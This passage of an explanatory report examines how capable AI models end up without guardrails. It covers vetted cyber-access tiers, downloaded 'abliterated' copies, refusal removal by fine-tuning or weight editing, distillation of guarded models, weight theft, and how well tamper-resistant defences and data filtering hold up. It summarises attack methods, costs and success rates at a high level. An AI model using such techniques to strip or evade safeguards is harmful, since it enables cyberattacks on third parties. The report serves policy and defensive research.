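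The expansion came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model that refuses less security work. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race* recounts OpenAI's examples of what each level of access allowed. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model helped a defender show that the flaw was real, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also attacked a live test target. OpenAI still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

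In August OpenAI introduced two tiers of access under its Daybreak security initiative. The Hacker News (2026) and TheNote's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber* describe them:

| Access | Who can get it | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with guardrails on hacking |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | The same general models, with fewer guardrails on work such as incident response and security assessments |
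| Daybreak Red | Organisations that show they have strong internal security and do lawful, authorised defensive work | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised for security |

GPT-5.6-Cyber seems to give defenders a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's security tests, even when Sol had Daybreak Blue access. Some of the difference could come from refusals that remain in Sol. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's V8, which Google fixed.

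### Objections to vetted access

Some defenders will not get access, or will get it too late. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access only after the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A small firm may have nobody with time to apply, or may not know it needs help until someone attacks it.

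OpenAI's partner programme partly solves the problem of access for small firms. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), it lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell. A small firm that can afford one of these vendors can benefit without its own approval. Free programmes such as Anthropic's help firms that have their own security staff, but those firms have to apply before an emergency.

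Defenders outside the United States face a further risk because their access depends on American companies and law. When US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, a foreign bank or hospital that relied on the model would have lost it through no fault of its own. Vetting can't remove that risk, so such organisations have good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

Criminals can also steal a vetted customer's access. They already trade in stolen AI accounts, and one with looser guardrails should be worth more to them. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Since June, OpenAI has required users of its most permissive hacking models to protect their accounts against phishing, the use of fake websites or messages to trick people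 into giving up their logins. That makes passwords harder to steal, but it doesn't necessarily protect an API key that an intruder finds on a company's server. If a key is stolen, the developer has to notice the unusual use and cut it off.

An employee of an approved organisation might misuse the model too. The developer has checked the organisation but may know little about each employee, and harmful requests may look much like the approved work. Companies can limit the damage by giving access to fewer people. Anthropic lets an administrator assign access to particular workspaces, and OpenAI considers an applicant's internal security before admitting it to Daybreak Red. Stored records can help investigators identify an insider, though probably only after the first misuse.

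Finally, every approval gives more people access to a capable model with fewer guardrails. If a developer approves thousands of users, some will probably be careless or dishonest. But vetted users don't receive the weights, so the developer can still monitor their use, block the most harmful requests and withdraw access.

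## How do people obtain models without guardrails?

People can get a capable model with few working guardrails in five ways that don't depend on a developer's approval. The easiest takes little more than a download.

| Route | Skill | Money and hardware | Guardrails escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a model that hardly refuses | Installing software | Free to download; small models run on a laptop, the largest need rented servers | Classifiers, monitoring and account controls; some refusals remain |
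| Download a copy that someone else has stripped | The same | The same | The same, plus most refusals |
| Strip a model yourself | Some machine-learning skill, and less as ready-made software improves | Under $1 to about $200 in published experiments, plus the hardware to run the model | The same, plus most refusals |
| Train a model on a guarded model's answers | A team that can train models | Many accounts and a lot of computing, for a leading model | All the guardrails around the original, though the new developer may add its own |
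| Steal a closed model's weights | Expert intruders or an insider | Unknown, plus servers to run the model | Classifiers, monitoring and account controls; the thief can then strip the refusals |

### Models that hardly refuse

Some open-weight models refuse hacking work so rarely that nobody needs to modify them. GLM-5.2, for example, never refused during CAISI's exploit tasks, which allowed up to 300 turns each.

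According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, British and American government testers similarly found that the guardrails on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, even in the version Moonshot hosted. Moonshot published the model's weights in July 2026.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to work on its safeguards, but the delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the tests were simulations. But results for GLM-5.2 from CAISI, which has no model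 to sell, support the same conclusion.

Other open-weight models refuse more. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Claude. But across all the models, compliance rose from 17% when a request stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the same request was framed as research. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can keep trying new cover stories without risking a ban, so even fairly good refusals may only delay them.

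The main obstacle is hardware. A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of weights times the size of each weight. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Rounding the weights to half a byte each reduces this to 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop can hold, but usually makes the model's output somewhat worse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about 1.4 terabytes even after such rounding.

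*Guardrails Under Test* calls the need for servers "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough of them could run the model and let other people use it. Renting servers restores some outside control because the rental company knows who is paying, though it may not know what the model is doing.

### Copies that other people have stripped

A person who wants a model that almost never refuses can download a copy that someone else has already modified to remove refusals. This takes no more skill than downloading the original. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified models on Hugging Face, tested 20 of them on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and help with crimes. The modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion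 weights complied as often as those with 70 billion. More than half of the modified models the study identified came in a file format designed for ordinary computers.

Compliance can be even higher. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot included two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. These figures measure how often the models complied, and their answers could still be wrong or useless.

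Copies of large models stripped of safeguards appear quickly. On August 14, 2026, Axios reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that on August 31 a Palo Alto startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and advertised it for hacking work that other models refuse. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, this version came out about three days after the original.

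The startup's model still won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒. The startup appears to be targeting developers who find the safeguards on models such as Fable 5 too cautious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were commercialising dangerous functions with no oversight.

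People who download a stripped copy also have to trust whoever made it. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many people, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including a hidden backdoor. The creator's own tests may be the only evidence of how well the guardrails were removed. Stokel-Walker found one creator who claimed that a stripped GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

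### What the counts measure

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration means editing a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had already found 8,608 in October 2025.

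The number didn't fall between October and July. The October study searched names and descriptions as well as tags, and it used a longer list of words, including "roleplay" and "unlock", which would pick up models that people use for writing fiction. The two 2026 figures may also differ in what they include, so they are a poor guide to growth over those two months. A tenfold rise since 2024 is too large to dismiss, although some of it may come from people uploading the same stripped model in several sizes and formats.

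A tag shows only how the uploader describes a model. Some uploaders add "uncensored" to attract attention, and others don't disclose that they have removed a model's refusals. Even a correct tag doesn't show what people want the model for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". Security workers whose legitimate requests keep getting refused have an obvious reason to want such a model.

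Download counts don't measure misuse any better. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and it hides or doesn't track the downloads of some models. A researcher who starts a fresh cloud machine every day for a month could add 30 downloads, while a criminal who downloads a model once and passes it to ten accomplices adds only one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also found that the top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so most of the thousands of copies attract little interest.

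The counts show that stripped models are easy to find. Neither the counts nor a complete list of downloaders could show how many people use these models to commit crimes.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

In the first stage of training, a model learns most of what it knows from trillions of words and pieces of words. Developers later use far less material to train it to recognise and decline certain requests, but its knowledge of those subjects stays in the weights. Someone who wants to undo the refusals therefore only has to change how the model reacts to those requests, without teaching it anything new about a subject such as hacking.

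One way is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Here, the examples show the model answering requests it would have refused. A few can be enough, because they all push the model in the same direction and it already has the knowledge it needs to answer. The change also carries over to requests that were not in the examples.

Abliteration doesn't need such training. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. When a model is going to refuse a request, its activations shift in a characteristic way, which the researchers call a direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce this shift, and the model mostly stops refusing. It keeps most of its ability because ordinary answers depend very little on that direction.

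*Guardrails Under Test* notes that models stripped of their refusals can perform measurably worse than the originals, and that the results are uncertain for the largest models. Someone has nevertheless removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make the work more burdensome.

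### What removal has cost

The published prices for removing guardrails come from experiments on models that are now old. In the best-known experiment, which Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes another experiment in which 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

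Removing the safety training from a larger model costs more, but not much more. Toh and Jain (2026) report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that Lermen and colleagues did this to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for under $200. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that the team needed a single graphics card and reduced the model's refusal rate to roughly 1%.

These prices cover only the computing for the successful method, not the researchers' time, the failed attempts or the cost of running the finished model. Someone removing the guardrails from a trillion-weight model today would need much more hardware than Lermen and colleagues did. But ready-made software has reduced the skill required. Michigan Public reports that removal used to take time and deep expertise, and that it had become dramatically more accessible in the months before May 2026.

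GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so Qi and colleagues never had its weights. They fine-tuned it on the harmful examples through a service that OpenAI sold to customers. Gomes argues that restricting open weights therefore leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is true of any closed model whose developer offers fine-tuning, but Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect harmful fine-tuning on its own service and revoke the result, while nobody can do either to a copy on someone else's computer.

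### The test of 21 open-weight models

The early experiments each tried one or two methods on a few models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a much broader comparison led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five with added defences against tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings per kind, or about 7,500 attempts in all.

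A separate model graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the tampered model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The team also measured how much general ability each model had lost, using 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score. One Llama model, for example, normally answered about 45% of the questions correctly, so a tampered copy had to get at least 40.5%.

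This limit matters because a badly damaged model can look dangerous on the harm score. When the team ignored the limit and chose the settings that produced the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The model would have answered almost anything, but probably not well enough to be much help.

With the limit in place, all 21 models still had at least one version that scored above 0.74 for harm. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest method averaged 0.84 across all the models, and ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker could have done nearly as well without finding the best method.

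Two of the nine kinds of tampering used harmless training material. They also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though much less than the other kinds did. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

The tenth is a limit the researchers set, not the typical loss. In the study, at least one successful attempt per model stayed within that limit, but many others may have done more damage. An attacker can make several attempts and keep the best one, as the researchers did, though each attempt gets more expensive as models grow.

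All 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. In a shorter follow-up, the team fine-tuned two larger ones on 64 harmful examples. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, both higher than the smaller Qwen and Llama models under the same kind of attack. Larger size did not protect models in that range, but the largest open-weight models have more than ten times as many weights.

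A convincing answer can get a high harm score even if it would not work, and the score correlated only moderately with other measures of harm (0.54 to 0.71). The study did not test whether a model stripped of its refusals could break into anything. It is strong evidence that people can remove refusals from small open-weight models and keep most of their general ability, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the resulting models are.

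In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models and that open models remain essential to AI research and accountability.

### Training on a guarded model's answers

A developer can also copy a closed model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run. But someone can also get around guardrails by distilling another company's model without permission.

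The student model learns from the teacher model's answers, which don't contain most of the teacher's guardrails. The classifiers and account checks stay on the original company's computers. The student could learn to refuse if the training material contained refusals, but a developer who wants a capable student has little reason to keep them. The developer can train the student to refuse afterwards or skip that step.

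The teacher's guardrails limit which answers the developer can collect. That may not be enough, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the training material contains little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect.

Strict guardrails can still make a difference. According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers wrote hacking challenges and tried to collect solutions from Fable, but its safeguards spoiled so many attempts that they gave up. They then collected solutions from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, because they judged the safeguards on both models to be weaker. If this account is right, Fable's guardrails led Z.ai to stop using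 Fable but did not prevent it from getting solutions from another model.

Most criminals can't do distillation on this scale, because they would need a team able to train a model and the computers to do it. But if a company distils a guarded model and publishes the student's weights, anyone, including criminals, can download the student and remove whatever refusals it has.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

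Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude in February 2026. In September it described further campaigns by seven of them and gave totals for five:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
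| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover such different periods that they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot's about 250,000 if it covers the full three months.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but it says Chinese companies gained access through resellers that create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or keys. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers to the customers and saving exchanges for training. SenseTime allegedly bought recorded conversations, and MiniMax allegedly set up a reseller through a shell company.

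All of these details come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It says it is highly confident it has identified them correctly, but outsiders can't check its account records. Other American developers have complained of distillation too. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026.

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method, but objects to large, covert campaigns that copy a model's abilities without permission. Those accused could argue that distillation is a standard technique, but that wouldn't answer the allegations about stolen cards and false identities.

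It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' progress. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in skills such as coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But the number of exchanges collected doesn't measure how much the companies' models improved as a result. Testing that directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled material, which only the companies could do.

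Z.ai's case shows how hard it is to separate the causes of Chinese progress. The company had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks, and Anthropic says the company also collected another model's solutions to hacking challenges. Both could have helped, since a model can first learn from worked solutions and then improve through practice. If distillation is the main cause, stopping it would slow the improvement of open-weight models, whose guardrails people can later remove. If practice and original research matter more, those models will keep improving even if American companies block every fraudulent account.

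### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied the weights of the best closed model would have a more capable model than any the public can download. Removing its refusals would be as cheap as removing those of an open-weight model, apart from the cost of the extra hardware that a very large model requires.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed model theft as of December 2025, and GTG-50020 failed to reach Anthropic's unreleased model. A thief would probably have to break into one of the developer's best-protected systems or recruit an employee with access.

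The size of the file offers some protection, because a large transfer is easier to notice. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. But Anthropic reports that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a single technology company. The thief would also need servers powerful enough to run the model. A government is more likely to have those than a criminal gang, and it would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only modest evidence that nobody has stolen a model.

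## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

Removing the refusals from a downloaded model takes little work because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Researchers are looking for safeguards that are harder to undo. Enough retraining can undo any of them, so a safeguard's usefulness depends on how much effort it takes to remove compared with other ways of getting the help it blocks.

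A safeguard that cost $1 million to remove would protect nobody if people could download an equally capable model without it for free. The same safeguard would stop nearly everyone if their only alternative were to train a leading model from scratch, for hundreds of millions of dollars.

However, only one person has to do the work of removing a safeguard. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the best-equipped person willing to share a stripped copy, and whether the average user could remove it matters much less.

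Developers have three main ways to make removal harder:

- **Data filtering** leaves dangerous material out of the training data.
- **Unlearning** trains a finished model to forget what it has learned about a dangerous subject.
- **Tamper-resistant training** leaves the knowledge in the model but tries to make later tampering fail or ruin the model.

Researchers often measure tamper resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens.

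### Training a model to resist tampering

Two well-known defences show how tamper-resistant training is supposed to work. With TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model so that it would still refuse harmful requests afterwards. With SEAM, the developer ties harmful and ordinary abilities together, so that training the model to be harmful also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

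Both defences assume that the attacker will retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested two attacks that need no retraining, abliteration and an even simpler trick in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. On the largest model tested, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the second trick added little, but abliteration worked very well. The table shows, for three public collections of harmful requests, the share that the model answered before and after abliteration.

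| Collection | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three collections. It also failed to cause the damage it was supposed to. The model scored 63.0% on a general-knowledge test before abliteration and 61.5% after.

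TAR looks much better in the table, but its results were unstable. Elsewhere in the paper, abliteration succeeds against TAR 77% of the time on HarmBench and 83% on BeaverTails. Even before any attack, the model's general-knowledge score was 47.4% with TAR, compared with 68.0% with ordinary refusal training, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

The success rates in the table somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. An attacker who picked a single version in advance got the SEAM model to answer 84% of the AdvBench requests but only 8% of the HarmBench requests. With ten versions, the figures rose to 96% and 93%, so the attacker needed little extra effort. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and nobody checked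 whether the instructions in the answers would work.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a remedy that simulates abliteration during training so that the model learns to withstand it. In their test on the 8-billion-weight model, the remedy reduced the success of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but harmful fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining the remedy with TAR gave the best overall protection. Fine-tuning then worked on 43% of requests, but abliteration still worked on 67%, and an attacker can try both and keep whichever works better.

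The remedy also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11% when used alone on a model with 1 billion weights. Kuo and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion weights, so they don't know how well it would work on the models that worry governments. They conclude that a robust defence would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge without the expense of training a new model. The developer trains a finished model until it can no longer answer questions about, say, dangerous viruses. At first this often seems to work. Some methods even stop a model from using dangerous information that a user has supplied.

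Unlearning can fail when someone tampers with the model. Tse and colleagues describe research that broke leading unlearning methods by retraining models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject. Those examples could not have taught the models anything about the subject, so unlearning must have hidden the knowledge in the weights without removing it.

Some researchers have tried replacing dangerous knowledge with false information, so that a model gives a wrong answer instead of none. According to Casper and colleagues, the false information often fails to carry over to related questions, and inserting it can disturb other things the model has learned. Developers may eventually be able to remove knowledge reliably, but for now an attacker can recover it with far less work than training the model on it from scratch would take.

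### Leaving the knowledge out

The best evidence that a safeguard can survive release comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), UK AISI's joint study of filtering training data, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. To find that material, the team searched for suspicious terms and then used a classifier to decide which of the documents containing them to remove.

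The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents, but the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

To measure resistance, the researchers retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might, and used test questions to see how much knowledge the models had gained. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The defences the team applied after training failed with less than a tenth as much retraining.

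If a subject was filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker has to train the model on that subject, which takes suitable material and enough expertise to choose it. Removing the model's refusals doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

But Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training data could be harder than paying for the computing, though they say it is unclear how much of a barrier that would be. The test questions also measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to help someone make one.

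A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When the researchers supplied a scientific paper or other text containing the answer, the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats. A person who runs the model on their own computer can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers, and the developer can't prevent this. The missing knowledge may still slow the model down, because human experts are better than beginners at finding the right papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether prior knowledge helps large models in the same way.

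Unlearning could in principle cover this gap, since some methods stopped models from using supplied information. But these methods were not tamper-resistant, so they fail against someone who downloads the weights.

OpenAI also filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but its own researchers found the filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a lot, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how. It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filters, since they can learn more from less material. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

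Despite these doubts, many experts consider filtering the best option available. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, call it "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Tse and colleagues also rank it among the most durable defences. These opinions are not entirely independent of the study, because Casper was a lead writer of the agenda and commented on Tse and colleagues' framework. But Tse and colleagues cite two other studies in support, one by Anthropic.

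### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general behaviors, such as producing insults.

Much of the dangerous material in biology is specialised facts that most users never need. A developer can remove thousands of papers about dangerous viruses from the training data without making the model noticeably worse at writing emails or software. Hacking depends much more on skills that programmers use every day. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding how a program handles memory, predicting what it will do with unexpected input and writing working code. A filter that removed everything relevant to hacking would also remove much of the coding ability that customers want.

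A model's ability to use supplied information also matters more for hacking than for biology. Someone whose model knows no dangerous biology has to find the missing facts. But much of what a hacking model needs is in the target itself, whose source code may be public, and software makers often publish descriptions of the flaws they have fixed. The model still has to work out how to use this information, which takes the general programming skill that the developer wants to keep.

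To restore a model's lost hacking skill, an attacker may not need the text that the developer removed, because the model can practise hacking tasks instead, as GLM-5.3 did during its training. This training takes more computing and expertise than removing refusals.

Tse and colleagues mention a newer idea that might eventually help. Researchers have trained small models with selected abilities in separate modules, so that the developer can withhold those modules and publish the rest. A company could then give a hacking module only to vetted defenders. Nobody has shown that this works in a large model, and hacking would probably be one of the hardest abilities to separate.

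### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported trying to reduce the hacking ability of a leading open-weight model before releasing it. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial phase. According to Maier's summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting flaws during that training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

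Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to build an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, with the software's built-in protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results for two other open-weight models as well:

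| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker could also close some of the gap with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need five attempts per task to do better than the other version did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may fail some of them however many attempts it gets.

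The model's score more than doubled even without the security material, which fits the view that hacking ability grows out of ordinary programming. The increase may have other explanations, because Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which already had some hacking ability, and its filter may have missed relevant material in the later training. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models from scratch, so Moonshot's result doesn't show how well filtering that thorough would work for hacking.

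Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't repeat the comparison without the version that Moonshot kept. Maier notes that companies rarely publish such comparisons. The figures are useful partly because a company that wanted to exaggerate its safeguards would probably have reported a bigger drop.

According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the released model later matched that closed model on three simulated networks. This result and Moonshot's claim can both be true, because a model can be worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been and still be very good at it. Moonshot compared two versions of its own model, while AISI compared the released version with another company's model.

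The tasks also differed. Moonshot tested the model on exploiting one known flaw at a time, whereas attacking a network takes many steps and a good deal of planning. Moonshot's heavy training of the model on long coding tasks probably helped with that. To show how much the data removal achieved, AISI would have needed to run the other version on the same networks.

Maier reports that Moonshot aimed to keep open weights from advancing the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that it considered K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Matching one closed model doesn't disprove that assessment, since others may be stronger. Moonshot had not promised a harmless model, and the match shows that a developer can meet a standard like Moonshot's and still publish a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands. The standard also loosens every time a closed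 model improves.

Moonshot's figures don't include how much retraining it would take to restore the lost ability, which is the most important measurement of tamper resistance. Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against deliberate harmful retraining before release. Retraining a model as large as K3.1 Pro would take many servers and a skilled team, so it could be expensive. But an attacker could instead download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's exploit test, according to Moonshot.

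## How capable are the models that anyone can run without guardrails?

Someone who downloads a model to escape the guardrails on closed ones usually gets a weaker model. Testers express the difference as a lag in months. They give open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks, find the earlier closed model that the open one matches, and count the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, for example, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on one set of tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

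How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the tasks and on what counts as a match. The lag also doesn't show how dangerous either model is. An open model five months behind a harmless closed model is harmless too, but it may be dangerous if the closed model could already break into company networks.

### UK AISI's July estimate

UK AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks that each need one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and eight suit experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels, though the expert result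 is only a rough measurement because it rests on eight tasks.

The second kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens in each.

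| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it came out.

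Both open models lagged further on the range than on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence about the lag than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them.

UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag therefore seems to have shortened, although the newer estimate is based on only two models.

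The open models were also cheaper to use. UK AISI compared costs at the prices the developers advertised for their own services:

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Narrow task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

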